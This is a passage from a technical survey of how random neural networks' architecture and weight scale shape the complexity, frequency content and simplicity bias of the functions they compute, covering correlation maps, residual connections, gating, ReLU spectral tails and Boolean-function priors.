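Tanh is high-disorder in the classification above, yet tanh networks with small weights are in the ordered phase under an earlier scheme by Poole, Schoenholz and others, which divides random networks into ordered and chaotic phases depending on their weights. Di Lillo and colleagues identify their sparse regime with the boundary between these phases, known as the edge of chaos, provided every layer has unit variance. Starting near this boundary helps information about the input pass through many layers during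 training.

The condition of unit variance resolves the conflict. It fixes σ_w² at 2.54 for tanh with zero biases, so the label "high-disorder" applies to that weight scale only. For other scales one first finds the variance q at which the layers settle, by solving

q = σ_b² + σ_w² E[φ(√q z)²],

and the slope is then σ_w² E[φ'(√q z)²].

The weight-scale factor α of the earlier experiments fits into these formulas easily. A uniform distribution from −s to s has variance s²/3. With Glorot and Bengio's range, multiplying this by the number of incoming values gives

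σ_w² = 2α² n_in / (n_in + n_out),

which is simply α² when neighbouring layers have equal width. Biases drawn evenly from −1 to 1 have variance 1/3.

If we treat the biases as normal, a tanh network with these biases and α = 1 settles at q ≈ 0.65 with a slope of about 0.54, so it is clearly ordered. The slope passes 1 at α ≈ 1.6 and reaches about 3.4 at α = 6. Without biases, the same network would already have a slope of 1.18 at α ≈ 1.6. These results agree with the pictures of Teney and colleagues, in which tanh functions are smooth at α = 1 and irregular at α = 6.

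Biases have this effect because every input receives the same ones. They add a shared component to the values of any two inputs, which raises the correlation between them. If biases supply a share g of a fixed variance, the correlation map becomes g + (1 − g)κ(u), and its slope is multiplied by 1 − g. For tanh at unit variance, a share of 15% brings the slope down to 1.

For ReLU, α = √2 keeps the variance constant when there are no biases. With smaller weights and fixed biases, the slope is α²/2 and the network is ordered. With larger weights, the variance grows from layer to layer, the biases lose their influence, and the correlation map approaches the bias-free map, which has slope 1. No weight scale therefore makes a ReLU network chaotic in this sense.

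The first layer in the two-input experiments has to be treated separately, because it has 2 inputs and perhaps 256 neurons, which makes σ_w² only 0.016α². At α = 1 the shared biases dominate, and even opposite corners of the square enter the first activation function with a correlation of 0.91, compared with −0.65 at α = 10. A larger α therefore spreads the points out before the first activation function, and it also makes later tanh layers separate them faster.

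### What remains after removing the constant

The regimes describe the whole function, including its constant part and its size, but some of the complexity scores don't depend on either. In *Phase Transitions in the Fluctuations of Functionals of Random Neural Networks*, Di Lillo, Maini and Marinucci (2026) remove both from random functions by subtracting the average over the sphere and dividing by the standard deviation of what is left. In the low-disorder regime, the result converges to a non-constant random function, and its spectrum stops changing with depth.

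One can calculate this limit for the Gaussian with a = 1, because repeated application of the map κ² = 3/(4 − u²) has a simple closed form. After many layers, the gap 1 − u is proportional to (1 − u₀²)/(3 − u₀²), where u₀ is the starting correlation. On an ordinary sphere, degree 2 makes up 86% of the remaining variance. The limiting shape varies slowly but is not constant, so a Fourier score that omits the zero frequency would level off at a low value as depth increases, while one that includes it would go to zero.

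In a tanh network with σ_w² below 1 and no biases, the outputs shrink towards zero with depth and become nearly linear in the input, as they do with PyTorch's default weights. "Ordered" then means that the signal vanishes, whereas a score that ignores the size of the output reflects only its nearly linear shape.

The 2026 paper is mainly about how much random networks differ from one another in quantities such as the area of the region of the sphere where the rescaled output exceeds a threshold. In the low-disorder regime, this area varies between networks however deep they are, and its distribution is usually not normal. In the other two regimes, the variation shrinks to zero with depth, exponentially for high-disorder networks and as a power of L for sparse ones.

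What remains of it is not always normal either. Di Lillo and colleagues find a normal limit exactly when

Q ≥ d/(2ν),

where Q is the lowest Hermite degree that contributes to the quantity, and ν depends on κ near its fixed points, the correlations that κ leaves unchanged. For the area above a nonzero threshold, Q is 2. ReLU has ν = 1/2, so the limit is normal on an ordinary sphere but not on spheres of higher dimension. For sine with a = 1, ν is about 0.59 and the same holds. Realistic inputs have many dimensions, so non-normal variation should be typical, and averages over random networks may then give a poor idea of the spread.

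### Residual connections

A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output. Teney and colleagues tested a version that computes h + φ(h), where h = Wx + b. It reduced complexity to some of the lowest levels they observed, whatever the activation function or depth. They explain that the connection bypasses the stack of nonlinear functions that would otherwise raise complexity.

The correlation map quantifies this explanation. Computing h + φ(h) is the same as using the activation function z + φ(z), which has a larger linear part than φ(z). Since the slope is an average degree, adding a component of degree 1 moves the slope towards 1, whether it started above or below 1. The table assumes unit variance, zero biases and a = 1.

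| Activation | Slope without residual | Slope with residual |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| ReLU | 1 | 1 |
| tanh | 1.18 | 1.03 |
| Sine | 1.31 | 1.05 |

Large weights provide a further reason. The outputs of tanh, sine and the Gaussian never exceed 1 in size, while h grows with the weights, so the linear path supplies most of the variance and the nonlinear part adds only small fluctuations.

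Transformers use a different version, which adds the result of each block to a running total. Suppose the total starts with variance 1, and each block normalises it, applies a map with slope s and adds the result, which also has variance 1. At block l, the gap between two nearby inputs grows by a factor of (l + s)/(l + 1). This factor approaches 1 with depth because each new term is a smaller part of the total. With s = 1.31, a hundred blocks widen the gap about 3.6 times, whereas a plain stack of a hundred sine layers would multiply a tiny gap by more than 10¹¹. With residual connections, the gap therefore grows as a power of depth, roughly L^(s − 1) after L blocks, instead of exponentially.

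In the low-disorder case, the same calculation gives slow rather than fast merging. Residual connections therefore weaken depth's effect on complexity in both directions, lowering complexity only where depth would have raised it.

### Gating

Gating multiplies two signals computed from the same input. Teney and colleagues used layers of the form

φ(Wx + b) · g(W'x + b'),

where g is the logistic function, an S-curve from 0 to 1, and the multiplication is entry by entry. Complexity then rose clearly with depth and weight scale, even for ReLU.

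Multiplying waves creates new frequencies. The product cos(3x) cos(5x) equals ½ cos(2x) + ½ cos(8x), so it contains a wave of higher frequency than either factor. Similarly, multiplying polynomials of degree 3 and 5 gives a polynomial of degree 8.

For random networks there is an exact counterpart. The weights W and W' are independent, so the average of the product is the product of the averages, and the correlation map of the gated layer is κ_φ(u) κ_g(u). Both factors equal 1 at u = 1, and by the product rule their slopes add up:

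κ'(1) = κ_φ'(1) + κ_g'(1).

The logistic function has a slope of 0.15 at unit variance, which gives a gated ReLU layer a slope of 1.15, enough to move it from the sparse to the high-disorder regime. When the values entering the gate have a standard deviation of 10, the gate is almost a step and alone contributes about 1.4 to the layer's slope. This explains why gated ReLU networks are sensitive to weight scale although plain ones are not. Teney and colleagues also cite earlier work in which multiplicative interactions made high frequencies easier to learn.

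Attention layers also multiply signals, since they weight information from earlier tokens by amounts computed from the tokens themselves. Teney and colleagues suggest that in a transformer, GELU activations, layer normalisation and residual connections lower complexity, which balances components that raise it, such as attention.

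## Dominant frequencies and sharp edges

"Low frequency" can mean that slow waves carry most of a function's variance, or that its spectrum falls off quickly at very high frequencies. The average frequency mostly reflects the dominant waves. The fall-off at high frequencies, called the tail, depends on how smooth the function is. ReLU networks have low dominant frequencies, but their kinks give them a heavy tail.

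### A kink and a smooth wave

The strength of a function f at angular frequency k is the size of f̂(k) = ∫ f(x) e^(−ikx) dx. If f dies away on both sides, integrating by parts twice gives

f̂(k) = −(1/k²) ∫ f''(x) e^(−ikx) dx.

At a kink where the slope jumps by s, the second derivative f'' has an impulse of size s, which contributes equally at every frequency. The kink's spectrum therefore falls as s/k². A Gaussian bump is smooth, so each further integration by parts gains another factor of 1/k. Its spectrum is proportional to exp(−k²/2), which falls faster than any power of k.

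The table compares two small networks, each with one input between −1 and 1, by the amplitudes of the waves that make up their outputs. The ReLU network 2 ReLU(x) + 2 ReLU(−x) − 1 has a V-shaped graph. The sine network sin(2 sin(5πx)) has two hidden layers of one neuron each. Each function has the same value at −1 and 1, so copies of it placed end to end meet without a jump. The ReLU copies meet at a kink, and the sine copies meet smoothly.

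| Cycles between −1 and 1 | ReLU network | Sine network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.032 | 1.15 |
| 15 | 0.0036 | 0.26 |
| 25 | 0.0013 | 0.014 |
| 35 | 0.00066 | 0.00035 |
| 45 | 0.00040 | 0.000005 |
| 55 | 0.00027 | 0.00000005 |

The V has 98.6% of its variance in a single slow wave, while the sine network has 95% at five cycles and nearly all the rest at 15. On a 64-point grid, their Fourier complexities are 2.1 and 7.0. But the V's wave is stronger than the sine network's at 35 cycles, and nearly 6,000 times as strong at 55. The V's waves above 30 cycles make up only 0.0006% of its variance in total, but they matter more for its derivatives, because differentiating a wave multiplies its amplitude by its frequency.

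The tail affects the Fourier score slightly. The V's score rises to 3.3 on a grid of 1,024 points and grows without limit as points are added, but it would need about ten million points to overtake the sine network's score. On practical grids, the dominant waves determine the ranking.

### Which activation functions have heavy tails

GELU shows how the two properties can come apart in a single neuron. The strength of GELU(wx + b) at frequency k is

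(|w|/k²) · (1 + q²) exp(−q²/2), with q = k/|w|.

The factor |w|/k² is the strength of a ReLU neuron with the same weight. A GELU neuron is 1.21 times as strong as the ReLU neuron at q = 1, 0.11 times as strong at q = 3 and 0.0001 times as strong at q = 5. GELU can therefore produce slightly more high-frequency content than ReLU within the range that a coarse grid detects, but almost none far beyond it.

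*Beyond ReLU* (Holzmüller and Schölpple, 2025) proves how fast the variance falls at high degrees ℓ in very wide random networks with inputs on a sphere. If the activation function is smooth except at zero, and the lowest derivative that jumps there has order s ≥ 1, the total variance at degree ℓ falls as ℓ^(−2s−2) at any depth, except in some special cases without biases.

| Activation | Lowest derivative that jumps | Variance at high degree ℓ | Average frequency as weights and depth grow |
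|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | First | ℓ⁻⁴ | Stays low |
| SELU | First | ℓ⁻⁴ | Rises slightly |
| GELU, Swish | None | Faster than any power | Rises slightly |
| tanh, sine, Gaussian | None | Faster than any power | Rises steeply |

The tail puts GELU with tanh, whereas the average frequency puts it with ReLU.

This distinction explains why Ghosh, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I*, could find a weaker low-frequency bias for ReLU than for tanh or GELU. When they trained small networks to reproduce smooth functions from quantum field theory, ReLU gave rougher and less accurate results. They explain this with the neural tangent kernel, which describes how gradient descent changes the outputs of a very wide network. The stronger the kernel is at a given frequency, the faster training removes errors at that frequency. For ReLU this strength falls as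 a power of the frequency, while for tanh and GELU it falls much faster, so training takes far longer to add very high frequencies.

Their claim is about tails and training, while the low scores of random ReLU networks reflect dominant frequencies before training. A light tail can also begin at a high frequency. For example, the spectrum of a tanh neuron with a weight of 50 starts to fall rapidly only at angular frequencies of around 50, or about 16 cycles between −1 and 1.

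### ReLU networks with many inputs

A ReLU network is linear within each of many regions, which meet along flat faces. Rahaman and colleagues showed in 2019 that, at high frequencies k, the spectrum of such a network with d inputs falls as k^(−d−1) in almost every direction, but only as k^(−2) in directions perpendicular to a face. The coefficients are at most proportional to the number of regions times the network's steepest slope. The known upper limits on both quantities grow exponentially with depth.

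Later work sometimes leaves out the slow directions. *Spectral Collapse in Diffusion Inversion* (2026), for example, quotes the bound only as k^(−d−1). For an MNIST image, which has 784 inputs, that would be k^(−785), leaving practically no high frequencies. But in a ReLU network with one hidden layer, each neuron varies only in the direction perpendicular to its crease, so over the whole input space, all of the network's waves lie in the slow directions. Along any straight line that crosses the creases, the output consists of straight segments joined by kinks, so its spectrum generally falls as 1/k² however many inputs there are.

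### Depth changes the size of the tail but not its rate of decay

The 2019 bound covers every possible setting of the weights, including very improbable ones. For wide random networks, Bietti and Bach (2020), in *Deep Equals Shallow for ReLU Networks in Kernel Regimes*, found that depth has a much milder effect. Their argument starts from the ReLU correlation map for two nearly identical inputs, whose correlation is 1 − t for some small t:

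κ(1 − t) ≈ 1 − t + 0.30 t^(3/2).

The fractional power comes from the kink. L applications of κ give 1 − t + 0.30L t^(3/2), so the power remains 3/2. Bietti and Bach proved that this power determines how fast the spectrum decays. The variance at degree ℓ therefore falls as ℓ⁻⁴ at every depth, and its size in the tail grows in proportion to L.

One can check this against the random networks that Di Lillo and colleagues sampled in 2024. On an ordinary sphere, the formula gives the fraction of the variance at a high degree ℓ as about 3L/(πℓ⁴), averaged over neighbouring degrees. All but 0.01% of the variance should then lie below about degree 14.7 times the cube root of L.

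| Depth L | Predicted degree for 99.99% of the variance | Measured degree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 14 |
| 20 | 40 | 36 |
| 40 | 50 | 48 |
| 60 | 58 | 52 |
| 80 | 63 | 59 |

The agreement is good, given that the formula is exact only at very high degrees. Increasing the depth from 20 to 80 lowered the degree needed for 99% of the variance from 4 to 1, but raised the degree needed for 99.99% from 36 to 59. Depth thus made the dominant frequencies lower and the tail heavier.

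Bietti and Bach concluded that the kernel description does not adequately explain the benefits of depth. Their ReLU kernels classified MNIST digits with between 98.60% and 98.67% accuracy for networks of two to five layers. Di Lillo and colleagues replied that the decay rate may not reveal the effect of depth, but the full spectrum does. Both results hold, because the decay rate determines how smooth the functions are, while the full spectrum shows how their variance is divided among frequencies.

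### Almost constant but still steep

As a ReLU network gets deeper, it approaches a constant, but its root-mean-square slope in any direction stays at 1 per radian because κ'(1) = 1. Applying the correlation map 80 times to two inputs at right angles gives a correlation of about 0.995, so their outputs typically differ by about 0.1. With a slope of 1, the output would change by that much within six degrees, so it must keep turning back, which produces narrow features.

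Di Lillo and colleagues interpret these features as isolated spikes that cover a negligible part of the sphere. They suggest that such spikes let a deep ReLU network express fine detail while its dominant frequencies stay low. However, a step in one of their 2025 proofs makes it doubtful that the spikes are rare in infinitely wide networks. It shows that the slope in a given direction at any point follows a normal distribution with variance κ'(1), which is 1 for ReLU. The slope at any given point therefore has a 92% chance of exceeding 0.1 in size, whereas a surface that was flat except for rare spikes would have a slope near zero almost everywhere.

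Low, narrow ripples over the whole sphere fit the calculation better. Some ripples are much taller than others. At depth 80, the highest and lowest outputs differed by 0.64 on average, about six times the typical difference between two distant points. Networks of finite width could still have rare spikes, because their slopes need not follow a normal distribution.

In an infinitely wide ReLU network, the many tiny kinks merge, and Di Lillo and colleagues proved that the resulting function has a continuous slope. But the slope is jagged, much like the path of a random walk, so the heavy tail remains.

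This roughness affects the number of critical points, which are the peaks, dips and saddles where the slope is zero in every direction. Di Lillo (2025), in *Critical Points of Random Neural Networks*, calculated their expected number for sufficiently smooth activation functions. On an ordinary sphere, this number settles at a constant in the low-disorder regime, grows in proportion to L in the sparse regime, and grows as κ'(1)^L in the high-disorder regime. The theorem does not cover ReLU, but in simulations of ReLU networks the count kept rising as the map's resolution increased. Di Lillo conjectures that the true number may be infinite.

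### Where the output exceeds a threshold

A two-class classifier often chooses one class where its output is above a threshold and the other where it is below. The boundary between these regions is a contour of the function, and its shape depends on both the function's smoothness and the network's depth.

For a step activation, two inputs with correlation 1 − t have a correlation of about 1 − 0.45√t after one layer. Further layers turn the square root into a fourth root, then an eighth root, so even extremely close inputs quickly become less alike. This is why, at infinite width, the contours of step networks are fractal, with a dimension that rises with depth. In a finite network, each contour consists of finitely many arcs, and wider networks add detail at smaller scales. In simulations by Di Lillo and colleagues, the measured contour length kept increasing with the resolution of the map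 for step activations, but not for ReLU.

With smoother activation functions, the expected length is finite. Depending on the regime, it shrinks, stays the same or grows with depth. For the Gaussian exp(−z²/2) and a threshold of zero, the expected length after ten layers is 0.4% of the equator's, and the outputs of nearly all such networks stay on one side of the threshold over the whole sphere. For tanh at unit variance, the expected length after 80 layers is about 700 times the equator's.

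For ReLU, the expected boundary length equals the equator's at every depth, but individual networks differ more as depth grows. At depth 80, a network's highest and lowest outputs lie on average about 0.32 above and below the midpoint of its range. This midpoint varies between networks roughly like a standard normal variable, so only about a quarter of them cross zero. The rest have no boundary, so the boundaries in that quarter must average about four times the equator's length.

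## How probable simple functions are under random weights

The prior over functions is easiest to measure for functions that map a string of n bits to 0 or 1, because there are only finitely many of them. For n = 7, there are 2⁷ = 128 possible inputs, and a function assigns 0 or 1 to each, so there are 2¹²⁸ functions, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A network gives such a function if it takes the bits as numbers and we read a positive output as 1 and any other output as 0. Each draw of weights then gives a list of 128 answers, and we can count how often each list occurs.

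### Repeated draws

Valle Pérez and colleagues drew 10¹⁰ sets of random weights for a network with two hidden layers of 40 ReLU neurons, which can express almost every function of seven bits. If all functions were equally probable, a sample of this size would almost certainly contain no function twice. Some functions appeared many times, and the counts ranged over as many powers of ten as the sample could reveal. Normal and uniform weights of several variances gave almost the same distribution of counts.

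When they ranked the functions by frequency, the probability of the function at rank r was close to

P(r) = 1 / (r ln 2¹²⁸) ≈ 1 / (88.7 r).

This is Zipf's law, which also describes how often words occur in a text, and here it has no adjustable constants. It gives the most probable function a probability of 1.1% and the least probable about 3 × 10⁻⁴¹. The 2⁶⁴ most probable functions, about one in every 2 × 10¹⁹, share half of the total probability. The sample covers only about the first ten of the 39 powers of ten that the curve spans, so most of the curve is extrapolation.

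### Probability and description length

The frequent functions all had low LZ complexity, calculated from the list of 128 answers. Valle Pérez and colleagues explain this with an upper bound that Dingle, Camargo and Louis derived for a wide class of maps with random inputs:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b).

Here K(f) is the LZ complexity of the function f, used in place of Kolmogorov complexity. The constants a and b depend on the network but not on f.

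The bound follows from a coding argument. If a short program can compute the probability of every function under random weights, one can build a code that gives more probable functions shorter codewords, so that a function of probability P needs about log₂(1/P) bits. The program and the codeword together describe the function, so its Kolmogorov complexity K is at most log₂(1/P) plus a constant. P is therefore at most about 2^(−K), so a function without a short description cannot be probable.

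The argument does not show that simple functions are probable. If every function had probability 2⁻¹²⁸, the bound would still hold, because no function needs many more than 128 bits. Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that the argument predicts the form of a bias without proving that one exists. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019) add in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* that the bound is rigorous only for true Kolmogorov complexity, and only when that complexity is large enough. Nobody has fully explained why the bound works so well with LZ complexity in systems this small.

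The pattern also appears with measures other than LZ complexity. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that probability also correlated with the size of the shortest logical formula for the function and with two measures of sensitivity to input changes. When they used random four-layer convolutional networks to label 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the more probable labellings had fewer images close to a boundary between labels.

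### A proof for the perceptron

Mingard, Skalse and colleagues proved that a bias exists even in the simplest network, a perceptron with no hidden layer and no bias term. Its input x is n bits, each 0 or 1, and it outputs 1 if w·x is positive, where w is the list of weights. The proof assumes that the weight distribution stays the same when any weight changes sign, as a normal distribution with mean zero does. Let t be the number of inputs for which the output is 1. Then every value of t from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1 has the same probability, 2⁻ⁿ.

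The proof draws the sizes of the weights first, then their signs. For fixed sizes, all 2ⁿ sign patterns are equally likely, and each gives a different t unless there are exact ties. The table shows this for two inputs and weights of size 2 and 1.

| Weights | Inputs with answer 1 | t |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1 | 10, 01, 11 | 3 |
| 2, −1 | 10, 11 | 2 |
| −2, 1 | 01 | 1 |
| −2, −1 | None | 0 |

An even spread over t is a strong bias towards functions with an extreme t, because there are very few of them. With seven inputs, the function that always answers 0 has probability 1/128. The seven functions with t = 1 that the perceptron can express have an average probability of 1/896. If all 2¹²⁸ functions were equally likely, t would lie between 40 and 88 more than 99.99% of the time.

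The paper describes this as a bias towards low entropy. The entropy of a function is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), with p = t/2ⁿ,

which is 0 for a constant function and 1 when the two answers are equally common. Low entropy implies a short formula, since one can simply list the exceptional inputs. The shortest formula has fewer than 2n · min(t, 2ⁿ − t) logical connectives, such as "and" and "or". A random perceptron with seven inputs therefore has at least about a 7% chance of needing fewer than 64 connectives. For a function chosen evenly, the paper's estimate gives about 2⁻⁶⁴.

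Among functions with the same t, random weights also favour simpler ones. For t = 64, the seven most probable functions were those that each copy one input bit, so their outputs form the list 0101… or a rearrangement of it. These are much simpler than most functions with t = 64. This bias is weaker with uniform weights than with normal ones, although the distribution of t is the same for both.

Adding a random bias term to the perceptron makes the two constant functions more likely, and the probability of each approaches ½ as the term grows. For infinitely wide ReLU networks without biases, Mingard and colleagues (2019) proved that adding a layer never raises the average entropy, whatever the inputs. The result also holds with biases if they are large enough or the network is already deep enough. It is the counterpart, for functions with yes-or-no outputs, of the flattening that depth causes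 in ReLU networks.

The coding of the bits also matters. If they are −1 and 1, a perceptron without a bias term gives opposite answers to opposite inputs, so t is always 2ⁿ⁻¹ and the entropy is always 1. Coding them as 0 and 1 amounts to adding a bias, because a bit equals (1 + x)/2 with x = ±1, and the weighted sum becomes

½ Σwᵢ + ½ w·x.

The first term is the same for every input and varies as much between draws as the second term does. In the paper's experiments, hidden ReLU layers soon restored the preference for low entropy, even with the −1 and 1 coding.

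### Long strings

In *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions*, De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2018) asked how many input bits one must flip to change a network's output. They coded the bits as −1 and 1 and treated wide ReLU networks as Gaussian processes. The table compares their results for long bit strings with those for a function chosen uniformly at random from all functions.

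| Average number of flips that changes the answer | Random ReLU network | Evenly chosen function |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the most effective bits | At least √(n / (2π ln n)) | 1 |
| Flipping bits in random order | Proportional to n, about n/3 in simulations | 2 |

For a string of 784 bits, this comes to about 4 well-chosen flips or 260 random ones.

Flipping one of the n input bits lowers the correlation between the old and new inputs from 1 to 1 − 2/n. The output changes by a random amount whose standard deviation is 2√(s/n) times the output's own, where s is the slope of the whole network's correlation map at 1. This slope is κ'(1)^L for L layers without biases, and it never exceeds 1 for ReLU. Random flips accumulate roughly like the steps of a random walk, so it takes about n/(4s) of them to change the output by as much as its typical size. This estimate is heuristic, but De Palma and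 colleagues proved that the number of flips grows at least in proportion to n.

The first formula is of little use for short strings. For n = 7 it gives 0.76 flips, which rules nothing out because changing the answer always takes at least one flip. In tests with 50-bit strings, 45% of the strings still had a neighbour one flip away with the other answer.

ReLU and tanh also differ less in these theorems than one might expect. De Palma and colleagues point out that the same growth with n holds for other activation functions, but with a different constant. The first distance is divided by √s, and s can grow exponentially with depth in tanh networks. At unit variance and without biases, 32 tanh layers would divide the distance by about 14. For 784 bits the formula then gives 0.3 flips, so flipping a single bit may well change the output. At a fixed depth, the output of even a chaotic tanh network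 becomes hard to change if the strings are long enough, but they may have to be far longer than those used in practice.

### Yang and Salman's objection

Yang and Salman repeated the sampling experiment of Valle Pérez and colleagues with other activation functions. They kept the two hidden layers of 40 neurons, coded the bits as −1 and 1, and drew 10,000 functions for each setting. With ReLU, one function made up more than 10% of the draws. With erf, an S-shaped function similar to tanh, repeats became rarer as the weight variance σ_w² grew, and at σ_w² = 4 no function came up twice.

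However, a lack of repeats is weak evidence against simplicity. A perceptron with seven inputs coded as −1 and 1 and no bias term can compute about 15 million different functions, each of which only compares a weighted sum with zero. Among 10,000 functions drawn uniformly at random from these, only about three pairs would match. A network could therefore produce only such simple functions and still hardly ever repeat one.

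Yang and Salman's calculation of the spectrum is stronger evidence. Any function of bits coded as −1 and 1 is a unique sum of products of its inputs. The majority of three bits, for example, is

½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃).

The degree of a product, meaning its number of factors, again corresponds to frequency. In a very wide random network, the products' coefficients are independent and normally distributed, with a variance μₖ that depends only on the degree k. With seven inputs, there are 1, 7, 21, 35, 35, 21, 7 and 1 products of degrees 0 to 7, respectively.

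For ReLU with σ_w² = σ_b² = 2, the constant term accounts for more than 80% of the variance, so the function that came up so often was almost certainly a constant. Much of that share comes from the biases, and without them the constant term would account for about half the variance.

An erf network without biases is an odd function, meaning that f(−x) = −f(x). It therefore has no products of even degree, including the constant term, so it cannot be constant. In the shallow erf networks, most of the variance had degree 1, so the functions were close to linear, even though random weights rarely produced the same one twice. Larger weights spread the variance to higher degrees. With 32 layers and σ_w² = 4, the variances μ₁, μ₃, μ₅ and μ₇ were equal.

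With equal variances, the outputs at two inputs are uncorrelated unless the inputs are identical or opposite. The 128 inputs form 64 opposite pairs, so the network's outputs amount to 64 independent coin flips, and each of the 2⁶⁴ odd functions has the same probability. Copying one bit and computing the parity of all seven bits (whether the number of 1s is odd or even) are both odd functions, so they are exactly as probable as an odd function chosen at random. Yang and Salman call this white noise on the odd functions.

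The coding of the bits does not explain the result. Yang and Salman repeated the experiment with bits coded as 0 and 1. No input is then the negative of another, so the restriction to odd functions does not affect the answers. The 32-layer erf network again showed no bias. Mingard and colleagues (2019) replied that such networks lie deep in the chaotic region and that ReLU networks most likely cannot behave this way. They thus limited where the objection applies, but accepted that the bias depends on the activation function and the weight scale.

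### Why the weak theorem permits white noise

White noise is compatible with Yang and Salman's theorem that raising the degree by two never increases the variance of a single product:

μ₀ ≥ μ₂ ≥ μ₄ ≥ μ₆ and μ₁ ≥ μ₃ ≥ μ₅ ≥ μ₇.

The covariance of a wide network is a power series in the correlation of its inputs, with no negative coefficients, so it is enough to check each power (x·y/7)^r. This power is the average result of picking r of the seven positions at random, with repeats allowed, and multiplying the values xᵢyᵢ at those positions. Repeats of a position cancel in pairs because (xᵢyᵢ)² = 1. The variance of a product is therefore the probability that its positions, and no others, are picked an odd number of times.

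With three picks, this probability is higher for any given single position (5.5%) than for any given set of three (1.7%), as the theorem requires. But there are 35 sets of three and only seven single positions, so degree 3 accounts for 61% of the variance in total and degree 1 for 39%.

As an odd number of picks grows, the picks mix the positions more thoroughly, and the probability of every odd-sized set approaches 1/64. High powers dominate the covariance of a deep chaotic network, so its variances end up equal. The theorem allows equal variances because it only forbids an increase. In the resulting white noise, degrees 3 and 5 together hold 88% of the variance.

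### One simple function or any function of a given complexity

A simple function can be far more probable than a complex one even if most draws are complex. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, because each extra bit doubles the number of possible descriptions. The probability P(K) of drawing a function of complexity K is this number multiplied by the average probability of one such function.

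The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, so if the probability P(f) of each one falls as 2^(−K), every level of complexity is equally likely. Zipf's law has the same consequence because it gives each doubling of the rank an equal share of the probability. There are 2^128 Boolean functions of seven bits, so each doubling gets about 1/128.

If the preference for simple functions were slightly weaker, most draws would be complex. Suppose P(f) fell as 2^(−0.9K), with K running up to 128. A single function with K = 28 would still be 2⁹⁰ times as probable as one with K = 128, but all the functions with K = 128 together would be about 1,000 times as probable as all those with K = 28. Half of all draws would come from the ten most complex levels.

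### Weakening the preference with tanh

In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) varied the prior by changing σ_w in tanh networks with a fixed architecture. The networks had seven inputs, each coded as 0 or 1, and ten hidden layers of 40 neurons. The team drew 10⁸ sets of normally distributed weights, with σ_w set to values from 1 to 8. As σ_w increased, the networks became more chaotic and their preference for simple functions steadily weakened. In ReLU networks, changing σ_w made almost no difference.

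At σ_w = 1, P(K) was nearly flat. At σ_w = 8, complex functions dominated, although the simplest functions were still an estimated 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. Because the average probability is only 2⁻¹²⁸, each of these simple functions would turn up about once in 30 trillion draws. If the decline is exponential over a range of 128 bits, P(f) falls roughly as 2^(−0.65K), which is too slow to offset the growth in the number of functions.

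In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, an earlier version of the study, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) describe the ReLU network as nearly identical to the tanh network with σ_w = 1. A flat P(K) has no preferred level, so this fits poorly with the proposal by Teney and colleagues that nearly all random networks of one architecture share a preferred complexity. The two studies measure different things, since Teney and colleagues score continuous outputs on a square and Mingard, Rees and colleagues score yes-or-no answers to seven bits. Still, a random ReLU network on seven bits produces many complex functions, although it produces simple ones vastly more often than choosing uniformly among all functions would.

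### What the weaker preference did to training

The researchers then trained the tanh networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors, and tested them on the other 64. They repeated this from 1,000 random starting points for targets of different complexity. A function picked uniformly at random from the 2⁶⁴ that fit the training data would get half the test answers wrong on average.

On simple targets, networks with σ_w = 8 made many more errors than those with σ_w = 1. The σ_w = 1 networks typically learned functions simpler than the target, and the σ_w = 8 networks learned more complex ones. The gap in errors narrowed as the targets became more complex, and both did badly on very complex targets.

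In a variation with 100 training inputs, the researchers discarded every solution above a chosen complexity limit. The errors of the σ_w = 1 networks hardly changed as the limit rose past the target's complexity, because these networks rarely found complex solutions. In 10,000 attempts, their solutions all had an LZ complexity below about 70, while the σ_w = 8 networks' solutions were all above that. For functions chosen uniformly at random from those that fit the training data, the error grew in proportion to the limit.

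Larger weights also change how gradient descent moves, so the worse results at σ_w = 8 may not come from the prior. Mingard and colleagues (2025) tested this by using untrained networks to predict the complexity of trained ones. If a function is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs, its chance of fitting m random training examples is about (1 − ε)^m. For each complexity level K, they averaged this chance over the five functions with the smallest errors and multiplied the average by P(K). The predictions captured the main trends at both weight scales and for several targets and training-set sizes. The average at each K is the same for both networks, so the predicted difference between them comes entirely from the prior.

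They saw similar behaviour in tanh networks trained on 1,000 MNIST images or 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. Errors on new images rose with σ_w and with depth. On MNIST, replacing a quarter or half of the labels with wrong ones made the target more complex and reduced the advantage of small weights. They could not calculate the chance of fitting the data for these larger problems, so the evidence that the prior is responsible is less direct. They also could not make the preference for simplicity much stronger than it is at σ_w = 1, so it remains unclear whether a stronger preference would help or harm.

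### Whether low entropy is simplicity

Functions with very low entropy have short descriptions. About 265 million functions of seven bits output exactly five 1s, so 28 bits are enough to specify any one of them, compared with 128 bits for an arbitrary function. But simple functions don't always have low entropy. Copying one bit is among the simplest tasks, and its entropy is 1. An erf network with tiny weights and no biases is nearly linear, but its entropy is also always 1 when bits are coded as −1 and 1.

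Constant functions also matter little for learning, because a training set that contains both answers rules them out. Only the relative probabilities of the remaining functions then affect what the network predicts. Yang and Salman's 10% for a single ReLU function is therefore poor evidence that ReLU networks generalise well. The bias within t = 64 and the success of the σ_w = 1 networks on simple targets are more relevant. Mingard and colleagues (2019) suggest that a strong preference for constants could even be a handicap when the two answers are equally common. Batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's values across a group of examples, makes ReLU networks less likely to be constant, and Mingard and colleagues suggest this is one reason it helps on balanced datasets.

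Insensitivity to flipped bits is another separate property. The table compares it with the other two for long strings.

| Function of n bits | Description | Entropy | Flips needed for a typical string |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Short | 0 | Never changes |
| 1 on one chosen string only | Fairly short | Almost 0 | About n/2 |
| Majority, for odd n | Short | 1 | About 0.4√n |
| Copy of one bit | Short | 1 | 1 |
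| Parity | Short | 1 | 1 |
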